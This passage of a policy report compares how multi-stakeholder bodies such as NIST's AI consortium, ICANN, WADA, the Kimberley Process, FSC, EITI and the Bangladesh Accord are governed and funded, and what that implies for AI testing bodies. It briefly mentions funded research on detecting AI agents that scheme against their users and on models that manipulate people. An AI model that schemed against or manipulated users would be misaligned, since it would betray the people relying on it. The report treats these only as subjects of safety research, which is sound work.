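If the consortium's charter had required two thirds of its 280 members to approve a change of purpose, 94 votes against would have blocked the new scope. But NIST could still have closed the consortium, started another and moved its staff there. The members would then have kept the old mission but lost the chance to work with NIST, which was why they had joined.

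A statute setting out the mission would have offered more protection, because Congress would have had to vote to change it. A statute would also have made the consortium harder to adapt as AI developed.

NIST spends public money, so voters can reasonably expect its programmes to follow the priorities of the government they elected. But measurement research can take longer than a presidential term, and members had contributed staff and expertise to a purpose that NIST then changed. A body that wants to keep the same mission through several elections needs some staff and money that the convener does not control.

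### The Coalition for Health AI

Two federal officials once sat, without a vote, on the board of the Coalition for Health AI, a private non-profit through which hospitals, technology companies and other groups write guidance on AI in healthcare. They were Micky Tripathi, who led health technology policy at the Department of Health and Human Services, and Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Both officials later withdrew.

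The coalition planned a network of "assurance labs" to test health AI products. Republican members of Congress objected that organisations with their own AI products might run the labs, and that large companies could use the tests to keep out start-ups. Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board in 2024, before the change of administration.

The two senior officials' seats had given them no power to approve or block the coalition's guidance. Their presence could still make the guidance look like future government policy, which helped the coalition attract members and gave its opponents a reason to attack it. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then the department's deputy secretary, publicly rejected the idea that the coalition spoke for the department.

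The new administration had much less power over the coalition than over NIST's consortium. It could not rename the coalition or ask its members to sign new agreements. The coalition had also found another way to influence hospitals. In September 2025, it worked with the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most US hospitals, to publish guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance was voluntary, but hospitals have strong reasons to listen to their accreditor because its approval can help them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

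The coalition therefore kept its independence but lost a likely path to official recognition. A developer could follow all of the coalition's guidance and still have to satisfy the FDA separately.

### Governments as advisers at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gives governments a role between observer and overseer. More than 180 governments belong to its Governmental Advisory Committee. The committee's representative on ICANN's board can speak but not vote.

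ICANN's bylaws require the board to take the committee's advice into account and to give reasons if it acts against it. If the governments adopt the advice by full consensus, which the bylaws define as general agreement without any formal objection, the board can reject it only with the votes of at least 60 per cent of its members. The two sides must then try in good faith to find a solution both can accept. If they fail, the board can still act against the advice, but it has to explain why.

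The board has 16 voting directors, so rejecting consensus advice takes ten votes, only one more than an ordinary decision takes when everyone attends. The 60 per cent rule matters more when directors are absent or have to stand aside because of a conflict of interest. With 12 present, seven could make an ordinary decision, but rejecting the advice would still take ten. The duty to negotiate and give reasons probably restrains the board more than the one extra vote does.

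Any one government can prevent full consensus by objecting, and this affected Amazon's application for the ".amazon" domain. Brazil and Peru opposed the application because the name also belongs to a region they share. The United States at first withheld its agreement, but after it took a neutral position in July 2013, the committee advised ICANN to refuse, and the board did so in 2014. In 2017 an independent review panel found that the board had relied on the governments' advice without properly judging for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse. ICANN eventually let Amazon have the domain.

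The case predates the 60 per cent rule, which ICANN adopted in 2016 when the US government gave up its special oversight role. It still shows a weakness of the advisory model, which is that a board may find it easier to defer to governments than to defend its own decision. One advantage of the model is that one country's election changes only one position on the committee. A new US administration could block consensus advice, but it could not rewrite ICANN's mission as NIST rewrote its consortium's.

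An AI body that copied this arrangement would have to consider who gained from the empty seats. If the three officials on the board of five developers, four civil society members and three officials moved to an advisory committee, nine directors would remain. Rejecting the committee's consensus advice would take six votes, so the developers would need at least one civil society member's support. But the developers would hold five of the nine seats, enough to decide everything else alone by simple majority. Raising the threshold for ordinary decisions to two thirds would restore civil society's power to block the developers.

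## What happens when the funding has an end date?

A body with fixed-term funding closes unless someone renews or replaces the money, whereas a permanently funded body continues until someone acts to close it. A funder who dislikes the body's work can therefore end it by doing nothing, without winning a vote or holding a seat. If the body is failing, the end date also forces its supporters to argue for keeping it, which they seldom have to do when funding is permanent.

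### Who can stop the money

| Source | Who can stop it | When | Likely effect on the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | At the end of the term, or earlier if the agreement allows | It plans its work around the funder's timetable |
| Membership dues | Each member | Usually once a year | It tries to keep its largest payers |
| Government appropriation | The legislature, and often the department that passes the money on | At each budget | Its priorities can change after an election |
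| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or a regulator that approves the budget | When the law changes, or at each budget approval | Unhappy payers have to lobby because they cannot leave |
| Fees for tests | Each customer | Before each test | It has a reason to please the companies it tests |
| Sales of standards | Readers, or a court or legislature that makes standards free | At any time | It has a reason to charge for access |
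| Endowment | Nobody outside, once the donor has handed over the money | Only if the investments do badly | It can survive long after it has stopped being useful |

Many bodies mix these sources, and the proportions matter. WHO, the United Nations health agency, receives both compulsory dues and voluntary donations, but dues covered only 16 per cent of its approved budget in 2020–21. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31. Donors cut back before then, and WHO reduced its planned 2026–27 budget by 22 per cent, to $4.2 billion.

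An endowment avoids renewals but is expensive. If a body costs $20 million a year and can safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment annually, it needs $500 million. Few donors would give that much to a body with no track record, and they could not easily get it back if the body failed.

### Before the renewal date

A funder's influence begins well before the renewal decision. A director who expects the largest funder to decide on renewal next year may avoid a project that the funder would dislike, even if nobody has asked the director to avoid it. Minutes and voting records would not show this, so outsiders can rarely measure such influence.

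An end date also limits which projects a body can take on. If a body with a three-year grant spends the first six months hiring and the last six seeking renewal, it has two years for its main work. Europe's AI standards committee needed 29 months just to get its first draft to public consultation. Reports on individual models are easier to finish in time, so a body that has to impress a funder will tend to prefer them to a standard that takes years to write.

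Staff with good offers elsewhere are likely to leave first, because a body with 18 months of funding left cannot guarantee them two years of work.

A body that must renew its funding repeatedly runs a large risk of closing. If it relies on three-year grants and has an 80 per cent chance of renewing each one, it has only a 51 per cent chance of lasting 12 years. In practice, the odds probably improve for a body that has already done good work.

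Short-term funding suits some projects. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, a non-profit, for a six-month project to test whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed the results before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, so the work did not require a permanent team. New tests will still need funding as models change.

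Founders can also set an end date deliberately, as the founders of the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety did, so that members have to decide whether to continue the work.

### A 15-month reserve and a three-year standard

Suppose a testing body spends $20 million a year, takes in the same amount and keeps $10 million in reserve. A developer that pays $8 million of the income leaves just as the body begins a standard that will take three years to write. If the body changes nothing, it loses $8 million a year and its reserve runs out after 15 months, 21 months before the standard is due.

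The body can still finish if it cuts its spending, but the cut gets larger the longer it waits.

| When the cuts begin | Reserve left | Cut needed to reach month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $10 million | $4.7 million a year (23%) |
| After 6 months | $6 million | $5.6 million a year (28%) |
| After 12 months | $2 million | $7.0 million a year (35%) |
| After 15 months | None | $8.0 million a year (40%) |

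A director has good reasons to delay cuts. Early cuts may drive away the experts writing the standard, and a new funder may appear. If none does, waiting a year makes the necessary cut 50% larger.

Conditions on the remaining money can matter as much as the total. Suppose the standard costs $5 million a year and other projects cost $15 million. If the body can spend its remaining $12 million of income freely, it can pay for the whole standard and shrink the other projects. If the other funders have restricted their money to those projects, only the reserve can pay for the standard, and it will last two years, one year less than needed. The body would also have to set aside some of the reserve for redundancy pay and leases, which would shorten that time.

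The developer's threat to leave is strongest early in the project. If it leaves after month 21, the reserve covers the rest of the work. A developer that wants to weaken the draft has most reason to make the threat before then, while the committee has little evidence about whether the draft works. A charter could remove the threat by requiring 21 months' notice from anyone paying that much, because the notice period and the reserve would together cover the full three years.

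Having more funders also helps. If one funder supplied the whole $20 million and had an 80 per cent chance of renewing, the body would have a 20 per cent chance of losing all its funding. With five independent funders, each paying $4 million and equally likely to renew, that chance would fall to 0.03 per cent. The chance of losing at least one funder would rise to 67 per cent, but the reserve could cover one funder's share for 30 months. This protection is weaker if all the funders are AI developers, since the same market fall or unwelcome test could lead several to leave at once.

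### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study and test frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors.

At first the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund, which put some distance between the companies' money and the choice of projects. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The fund lost its independent administrator even though no funder had pulled out. The Forum, an association of AI developers, now manages grants for research that could embarrass its members.

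The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, would share over $5 million. They include work by Apollo Research on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users, and tests by SecureBio of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Both subjects are uncomfortable for developers, so the list is some evidence against a bias towards harmless research. It is weaker evidence about the Forum's own choices, because the fund invited the proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge.

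That round used roughly half of the original $10 million, and an earlier round in 2024 came out of the same fund. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. In its announcement, the Forum did not state the remaining balance or mention any new contributions, so a researcher whose project succeeds cannot count on a second grant. Narrow projects make sense for a fund that is running down, though the Forum might have preferred them anyway.

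### The Global Partnership on AI

The critical date for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was December 2023, when the agreement to host its secretariat ended. Canada and France led the creation of GPAI as a forum for governments and AI experts, and it began in 2020 with 15 members. Canada funded a support centre in Montreal and France funded one in Paris to organise the experts' work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, hosted the secretariat under the agreement with the two countries.

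The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. It also describes problems that more money would not have solved. Other members thought Canada and France controlled the work. Experts had expected to make policy recommendations, while several governments wanted them to produce practical tools.

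During 2023 the members tried and failed to negotiate a new hosting agreement. They extended the old one by six months, to 30 June 2024, while a small group looked for a permanent model. The group's two options were to keep the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or to merge with the OECD's own AI work (GPAI, 2024). GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March. Ministers had until 28 June to comment on the final plan, and silence counted as approval.

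The date moved only once, while the Do Not Track group's deadlines kept moving for seven years. One likely reason is that all of GPAI's members stood to lose their secretariat if they failed again, whereas advertisers were content without a Do Not Track standard.

The merger removed the need for a separate funding agreement. The secretariat now relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, and the plan called for €20,000 a year from members that do not pay into that budget. Before the merger, GPAI members contributed €54,000 each, which would have raised about €1.6 million a year if all 29 had paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The comparison is rough because the national centres had their own budgets.

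GPAI gave up its independence in exchange for this stability. Its secretariat works under OECD rules. Companies, civil society groups and trade unions can speak in the main decision-making meeting but cannot vote.

The support centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, stayed outside the shared budget. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists all three as part of the merged partnership. Each still depends on its own government for funding. Canada, for example, could end the Montreal centre's projects by cutting its funding, and the other members would have no vote on the cut.

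### The American and British testing institutes

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, faces a funding decision every year. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for the centre (Members of the U.S. House, 2026). A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

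The bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis and authorise funding for six years. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could decline to do so in any of them.

The administration has separately requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million, slightly above the figure from Congress. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by 14 per cent. Fiscal 2027 began in October without a full budget, and the government was running on temporary funding until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary funding usually keeps agencies near the previous year's spending, so the centre could not safely rely on the increase to hire staff.

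Money is only part of the centre's trouble. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office that has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. A small budget is unlikely to explain a dismissal in the first week, though it could explain some of the departures.

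The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money and a longer plan. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that funds it, set out £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. A four-year plan makes it easier to offer long contracts and begin slow research. However, DSIT treats the figures as a guide and can move money away from programmes that underperform. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6 per cent less than the first.

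Founders Pledge warned in 2026 that political support for Britain's AI safety work had weakened and that the government could dismantle that work quickly. In October the government instead promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, the money would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million. The government could still remove the money in a later budget.

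### When the United States stopped paying for anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing in sport, divides its seats between governments and the Olympic movement. The International Olympic Committee provides half the money and governments provide the rest. The United States, which owes more than any other country, stopped paying in 2024 in protest at WADA's handling of 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive before the Tokyo Olympics.

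President Biden's administration withheld the first payment to WADA, and President Trump's withheld the next two. According to Mile. A Minute.'s *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), the total debt has reached $11.4 million. The United States had used the tactic before, holding back $1.3 million while it pressed for more independence on WADA's executive committee, Sports Integrity Initiative reported in 2021.

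When a government doesn't pay its dues, WADA can lose twice that amount, because the Olympic movement matches government contributions. The American dues for 2026 were almost $4 million, or about 8 per cent of WADA's forecast budget. Losing the matching money as well would raise the loss to 15 per cent. In the invented example, if another funder had been matching the departing developer's $8 million and left too, the reserve would last only seven and a half months.

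WADA has coped so far. It ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024, then left posts unfilled, replaced some meetings with video calls and reduced its research funding. In February 2026 its president, Witold Bańka, called the agency "financially very stable" (WTOP, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reported that by November WADA's risk committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk. The board still approved an 8.5 per cent increase for 2027, mostly from extra government funding and a 3 per cent annual rise in contributions. No single government contributes so much that WADA would close without its money, but research grants are easy to cut when a government stops paying.

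Under WADA's statutes, countries that do not pay their dues lose their seats, and the United States lost its place on the executive committee in January 2025. In June 2026, the committee discussed moving some Olympic drug testing from the host country's agency to an independent one. The United States will host the next Summer Games, in Los Angeles, but WADA did not invite it because of its unpaid dues. The White House drug policy director, Sara Carter, called the exclusion unjustifiable (Associated Press' *US drug czar blasts WADA, saying proposed changes could undermine clean sport* (2026)). The United States also had no vote in November, when the board approved limits on how far host countries can plan the testing at their own Games, though it will be the first country affected.

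The United States has not obtained the outside audit of WADA that it wanted. A US spending law from February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors have reviewed the agency, and WADA has rejected that demand. WADA did begin reforms after the Chinese case, but the scandal was itself a strong reason to reform, so it is unclear how much the missing money contributed.

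### A levy that payers cannot withhold

WADA cannot make a government pay, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has far more power over its payers. The PCAOB is a private non-profit that inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act lets the PCAOB charge public companies an annual fee in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers have also paid since 2011. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor cannot give a company a clean opinion on its accounts while the company's fee is overdue. Listed companies need that opinion, so refusing to pay would hurt them more than paying would.

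Most of the PCAOB's money comes from audited companies rather than audit firms, so a firm that resents a harsh inspection cannot retaliate by withholding the PCAOB's largest source of income. The companies are not entirely neutral, since they hire the auditors and may prefer a less demanding audit.

If the invented testing body had a levy like this, the developer that paid $8 million could not withdraw the money, and the three-year standard would not depend on the reserve. To cut the funding, the developer would have to lobby whoever controlled the levy. At the PCAOB, that means the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the budget every year, and Congress, which can change the law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the Commission, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

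An AI body could not create such a levy in its own charter, because only a law can make companies pay whether or not they want to belong. A private body would need some other leverage over developers, and some proposals for US frontier AI bodies would tie funding to model access. Without such leverage, the largest payer could withhold its money, as the United States could at WADA, and its share may be large enough that the body would close without it.

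## Which multi-stakeholder bodies in other fields lasted, and why?

Multi-stakeholder bodies have lasted under very different decision rules, often because members would lose something by leaving. The Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, has lasted since 2003 even though any member government can veto a change to it, partly because members are supposed to refuse rough diamonds from countries outside it. The veto has also kept its purpose almost as narrow as it was at the start, so survival is weak evidence that a charter works well.

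### Evidence from hundreds of bodies

*Transnational public-private governance initiatives in world politics* (Westerwinter, 2019) introduced a dataset of 636 initiatives, created between 1885 and 2017, in which governments or intergovernmental organisations work with companies and civil society on cross-border problems. The data cover each initiative's scope, functions, participants and institutional design. Such initiatives have flourished since the late 1990s.

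In 2017, 567 of the 636 initiatives, or 89 per cent, were still operating. If their average age were 12 years, about 1 per cent would have closed each year. The body in the earlier example, which had to renew a grant every three years, had only a 51 per cent chance of lasting 12 years. But the 89 per cent figure probably overstates how well these initiatives last, because many were young in 2017 and those that failed quickly left fewer records for a researcher to find.

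The dataset is less useful for studying decision rules. Reinsberg and Westerwinter (2019) point out in *The global governance of international development* that such initiatives often lack an independent secretariat or formal decision-making procedures. Of 131 initiatives that the European Union had joined, only 28 per cent had both a secretariat and a founding document. A comparison of unanimity with majority rule would have to exclude every initiative without a written rule.

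Research on intergovernmental organisations has tested survival more directly. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, analysed 150 of them using data spanning two centuries and found that the only significant predictor of death was secretariat size, with better-staffed organisations lasting longer. Staff can look for new tasks and allies when governments lose interest, although governments may also give more staff to organisations they already mean to keep. Other research links survival to a large and varied membership.

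In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally end an organisation, because few members are essential and the remaining ones may band together. This reasoning applies better to a body with dozens of member states than to one with six AI developers.

An organisation can also survive only on paper. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) describes how Germany withdrew from the conventions behind several European river commissions in November 1936. The Elbe, Oder and Danube commissions never met again, but nobody officially dissolved them, so a count of closures would leave out all three.

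### A harsh verdict on 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) looked at whether multi-stakeholder initiatives protect people from abuses by companies. The non-profit had spent ten years studying 40 initiatives that set international standards. Each had a multi-stakeholder governing body, standards that affected human rights, and a way to check compliance, such as monitoring or a complaints process. MSI Integrity's *Introducing the MSI Database* describes a related catalogue of 45 initiatives.

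MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed. It thought the initiatives were useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, but not for holding companies to account or helping victims obtain a remedy. It also criticised how rarely workers and local communities sat on the governing bodies, which meant that non-profit organisations usually spoke for them.

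MSI Integrity's review did not compare industries that had a multi-stakeholder initiative with similar industries that had none, so it is better evidence that these bodies fell short of their promises than that they made no difference. The review also cannot separate the effect of a decision rule from the effects of weak monitoring or too little money.

ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards organisations, welcomed MSI Integrity's research. Its *Response to MSI Integrity report* agreed that standards bodies are only one of the many kinds of organisation that must act together to protect human rights. Some buyers may infer from a product label that standards bodies aim to do more than this.

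Bennett Freeman, who helped set up some of these initiatives, gave a stronger defence in a commentary excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. Freeman defended four of them, including the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), as imperfect responses to problems that had seemed intractable, and thought it fairer to judge them by their limited purposes. Freeman accepted that all four had applied their standards inconsistently and urged them to study the findings closely.

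Both replies came from people with a stake in the subject, but Freeman's point about purpose affects how to read the evidence, because a body that promises to publish mining revenues can keep that promise while corruption continues.

### Four charters side by side

The four bodies in the table differ in who votes and in what happens after a disagreement. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for managing forests and labels the wood from them. The EITI gets governments and companies to publish what companies pay for oil, gas and minerals. The Bangladesh Accord made clothing brands pay for safety inspections at their suppliers' factories.

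| | FSC | Kimberley Process | EITI | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1993 | 2003 | 2003 | 2013 |
| Decision rule | A majority in each chamber | Consensus of governments, with no fallback vote | Consensus, then a supermajority with support from every constituency | Committee decision, then binding arbitration |
| Seats | Environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes | Governments decide, while industry and civil society observe | Countries, companies and civil society | Equal numbers for brands and unions, with a neutral chair |
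| Money | Mostly fees from certified businesses | Funding arrangements for the secretariat that members agree | Mainly contributions from governments and companies | Fees from brands, based on how much they buy |
| Output | Certification of about 160 million hectares by the mid-2020s | Certificates for rough diamond shipments | Revenue disclosure in more than 50 countries | Inspections of more than 1,600 factories |
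| Crises | Greenpeace International left in 2018 | Global Witness left in 2011, and talks on the definition keep failing | Azerbaijan and the United States left in 2017 | Local opposition and a court case nearly closed its Dhaka office |
| Later state | Still certifying, with a larger rival | 60 participants in 2026, with the same core definition | Wider disclosure rules than at the start | A successor agreement since 2023 |

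Three of the four bodies have lasted more than 20 years, each with a different decision rule. Four cases chosen because they are well known are not enough to show which rule makes a body last, but they show how each rule works under strain.

### How consensus froze the Kimberley definition

Governments, diamond companies and campaigners created the Kimberley Process in response to civil wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, where armed groups sold diamonds to pay for fighting. Each shipment of rough diamonds needs a government certificate. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) requires consensus for decisions and for changes to its text. If consensus proves impossible, the chair is to "conduct consultations", and the scheme does not provide for a vote after that.

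Industry and civil society attend as observers. The World Diamond Council's *WDC Newsletter 46* explains that they can argue over the text on equal terms with governments, but only governments decide. A country suspected of breaking the rules must consent to a review mission, and the scheme asks everyone involved to keep compliance matters strictly confidential.

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, which leaves out violence by governments themselves. According to Global Witness, the campaign group that first exposed the trade, Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. Civil society groups walked out of a Kimberley meeting in Kinshasa in June 2011 (Global Witness, 2011). The Process later authorised exports by two companies in Marange,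 and Global Witness resigned as an observer. It also criticised the Process for failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and years of rule-breaking by Venezuela.

Global Witness had no vote in the Kimberley Process when it left. Most of the other civil society groups stayed and kept pressing for a wider definition of conflict diamonds, although IMPACT, a Canadian group that had also helped to found the scheme, withdrew in December 2017. A three-year reform effort ended in 2019 with changes that IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) called insignificant. Governments failed again to agree on reform in 2022.

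By November 2025 the members seemed close to agreeing on the words "systematic or widespread violence", but they disagreed about whose violence would count. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that Western countries wanted to include armed forces acting for a state, while many African producers objected that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) rejected the idea that one group was to blame, since "vetoes came from all sides". The European Union regretted the result and repeated that diamonds must never fund conflicts of any kind (EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025)).

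The next annual meeting, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with the definition of conflict diamonds still unresolved. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the civil society coalition told delegates that members could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war against Ukraine. The same dispute had already prevented the 2023 meeting from agreeing on a final communiqué, the first such failure in the scheme's history. Russia accounts for nearly a third of the world's diamonds, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*.

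At the same New Delhi meeting, however, the members agreed how to fund their secretariat from 2027 to 2029. They also approved its 2027 budget and chose Armenia to chair in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026). GJEPC's *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best* records that the secretariat had faced a serious funding problem in May.

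In the same week, under the same consensus rule, the members agreed on a budget but deadlocked over a new definition, probably because failing to agree had different consequences in each case. If they had not agreed on funding, they could all have lost the secretariat. The deadlock over the definition leaves the old one in place, which suits a government that does not want outsiders to examine its own forces.

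A fallback vote would give objectors more reason to compromise, because a small group could no longer block a proposal alone. The 60 participants represent 86 countries, with the European Union and its members counted as one participant. If all 60 voted under a two-thirds rule, it would take 21 to block a proposal, so the 15 countries in the African producers' association would need six allies. The losers might still ignore the result, as the countries that lost the Codex vote on ractopamine did. A small producer that left would lose its main export markets, but one as large as Russia could more easily find other buyers or organise a rival scheme.

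### Chambers and the loss of Greenpeace

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has no governments among its voting members. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) cites it as an example of a body that makes and administers rules without answering to an intergovernmental organisation. The FSC's founders first gave economic interests a quarter of the votes and environmental and social groups the rest. Since 1996, the economic, environmental and social chambers have each held a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half.

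Half of one chamber's votes, a sixth of the total, can stop a motion. New members do not change the balance between chambers. If 300 timber companies joined, they would dilute the votes of other companies, but the environmental chamber would still hold a third of the total.

Giving each FSC chamber a fixed share of the votes also limits the effect of a resignation. In March 2018 Greenpeace International, a founding member, announced that it would not renew its membership. It complained that the FSC applied its standards unevenly between regions and had become a tool for extracting timber. On an ordinary board, its departure would have given companies a larger share of the votes, but at the FSC its share passed to the other environmental groups. Those groups may have been more content with the FSC than Greenpeace, so the environmental chamber could still have become less demanding.

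Chambers can keep an old rule in place for a long time. For 28 years, the FSC refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after 1994. Critics argued that the cut-off gave companies that had cleared forest later no reason to repair the damage. Supporters feared that relaxing it would reward deforestation. In 2022, after years of work on a compromise, the members agreed to let companies that had cleared forest between 1994 and 2020 seek certification if they made amends.

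In 1999, European forest owners launched a rival to the FSC, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which covers more forest than the FSC. Businesses that disliked the FSC's rules could switch to it without waiting for a vote to change them. This probably reduced conflict inside the FSC by drawing away some opponents, but it also gave timber companies a choice of labels. A demanding AI body would likewise risk losing developers if they could get an easier certificate elsewhere.

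The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has lasted because retailers and publishers want its label on wood and paper. Forest managers therefore pay for the label, and the FSC's income no longer depends on a charitable foundation's decisions. Forest managers also choose and pay the firms that inspect them, which creates a conflict of interest. The FSC tries to limit this by requiring the firms to be accredited.

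### A vote in reserve at the EITI

The EITI's board tries for consensus, but its chair can call a vote. A decision then needs a supermajority that includes at least a third of the votes from each constituency, which is a lower bar than a majority in each. If a constituency had six votes, two in favour would meet this threshold, so the other four could not block a proposal with wide support elsewhere.

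Each participating country also has its own group of government, company and civil society representatives. The EITI's *Right questions*, a reply to an MSI Integrity study of these groups, counted 48 of them, with well over 1,000 members in total. The EITI accepted that MSI Integrity had asked the right questions about how the groups worked, but disputed some of the answers.

A seat on a national group gives its holder little power if the government can arrest them or cut their funding. The EITI board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society, and Azerbaijan immediately left. The EITI lost a member and a source of information about that country's oil income, but it could act without Azerbaijan's consent, whereas the Kimberley Process needs a country's consent even to send a review mission.

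The United States ended its own participation that November, but the EITI continued and later required countries to publish new contracts and the real owners of companies. The Kimberley definition, by contrast, has not changed. The fallback vote may have helped by making refusal less useful, but the subject was also easier, because publishing a contract does not require a government to accept blame for violence.

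### Renewal dates at the Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord, a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined. The steering committee had up to three seats for brands and up to three for unions, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

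Neither side could outvote the other with its own members. If a brand broke its promises, a union could take the dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then to binding arbitration that national courts could enforce. Equal seats would have mattered much less if the unions could only complain. Two global union federations brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

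The brands' funding covered the full term of the contract. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much it bought from Bangladesh. The brands also promised to keep buying from the country for at least the first two years and to make sure factories could afford repairs, so inspectors could plan around known commitments.

The Accord's end date still led to a dispute over who would control inspections. Brands and unions signed a three-year successor before the first contract expired in 2018, but factory owners and the government wanted inspections under local control, and a court case threatened to shut the Accord's office in Dhaka. A settlement in 2019 led to a new council, which took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners now have a third of its seats, alongside brands and unions.

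In 2021 the parties extended the Accord by three months to finish negotiating an international agreement. That agreement's replacement took effect in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more. The Accord survived partly because its unions campaigned for each renewal and could embarrass brands that refused. A body whose civil society members can't organise that sort of pressure will probably find it harder to renew its agreement.

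### Separating a long life from good results

The Accord has the clearest evidence of results among the four. Its engineers listed hazards such as locked exits and weak columns, then checked whether the factories had fixed them. After the first five years, factories had completed about 85 per cent of the repairs identified in the initial inspections.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety complicates the case for equal seats. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set it up in 2013 without giving unions equal control. It reported 93 per cent of repairs complete when it closed, as planned, at the end of 2018. This figure and the Accord's cover different factories and come from the schemes themselves, so they do not show which scheme worked better. They suggest, though, that money, inspections and the threat of losing orders can produce repairs without a union veto. Union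 power may have mattered more for keeping the Accord going after 2018.

The evidence that the Kimberley Process worked is much weaker. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended before it began, so it can't be credited with ending them. It may have made it harder for rebels to sell diamonds later, but there are no reliable records of smuggling. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition says some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, and it considers many of the visits box-ticking exercises.

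The Kimberley Process may have survived partly because it requires little of governments. They can sell certified diamonds at little political risk, and some might leave if the scheme also examined their armies. There is also reason to be cautious about tougher measures, since the civil society coalition argues that the embargo on the Central African Republic, which came without strong supporting measures, fuelled smuggling and violence.

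The usual figures for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), such as forests certified and payments published, measure activity rather than results. A certified forest may have been well managed before anyone inspected it, and a published payment may lead to no investigation. Studies of both bodies have found mixed results. A funder deciding whether to renew an AI testing body would learn more from the number of dangerous faults that developers fixed than from the number of members or tests.

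### What carries over to AI

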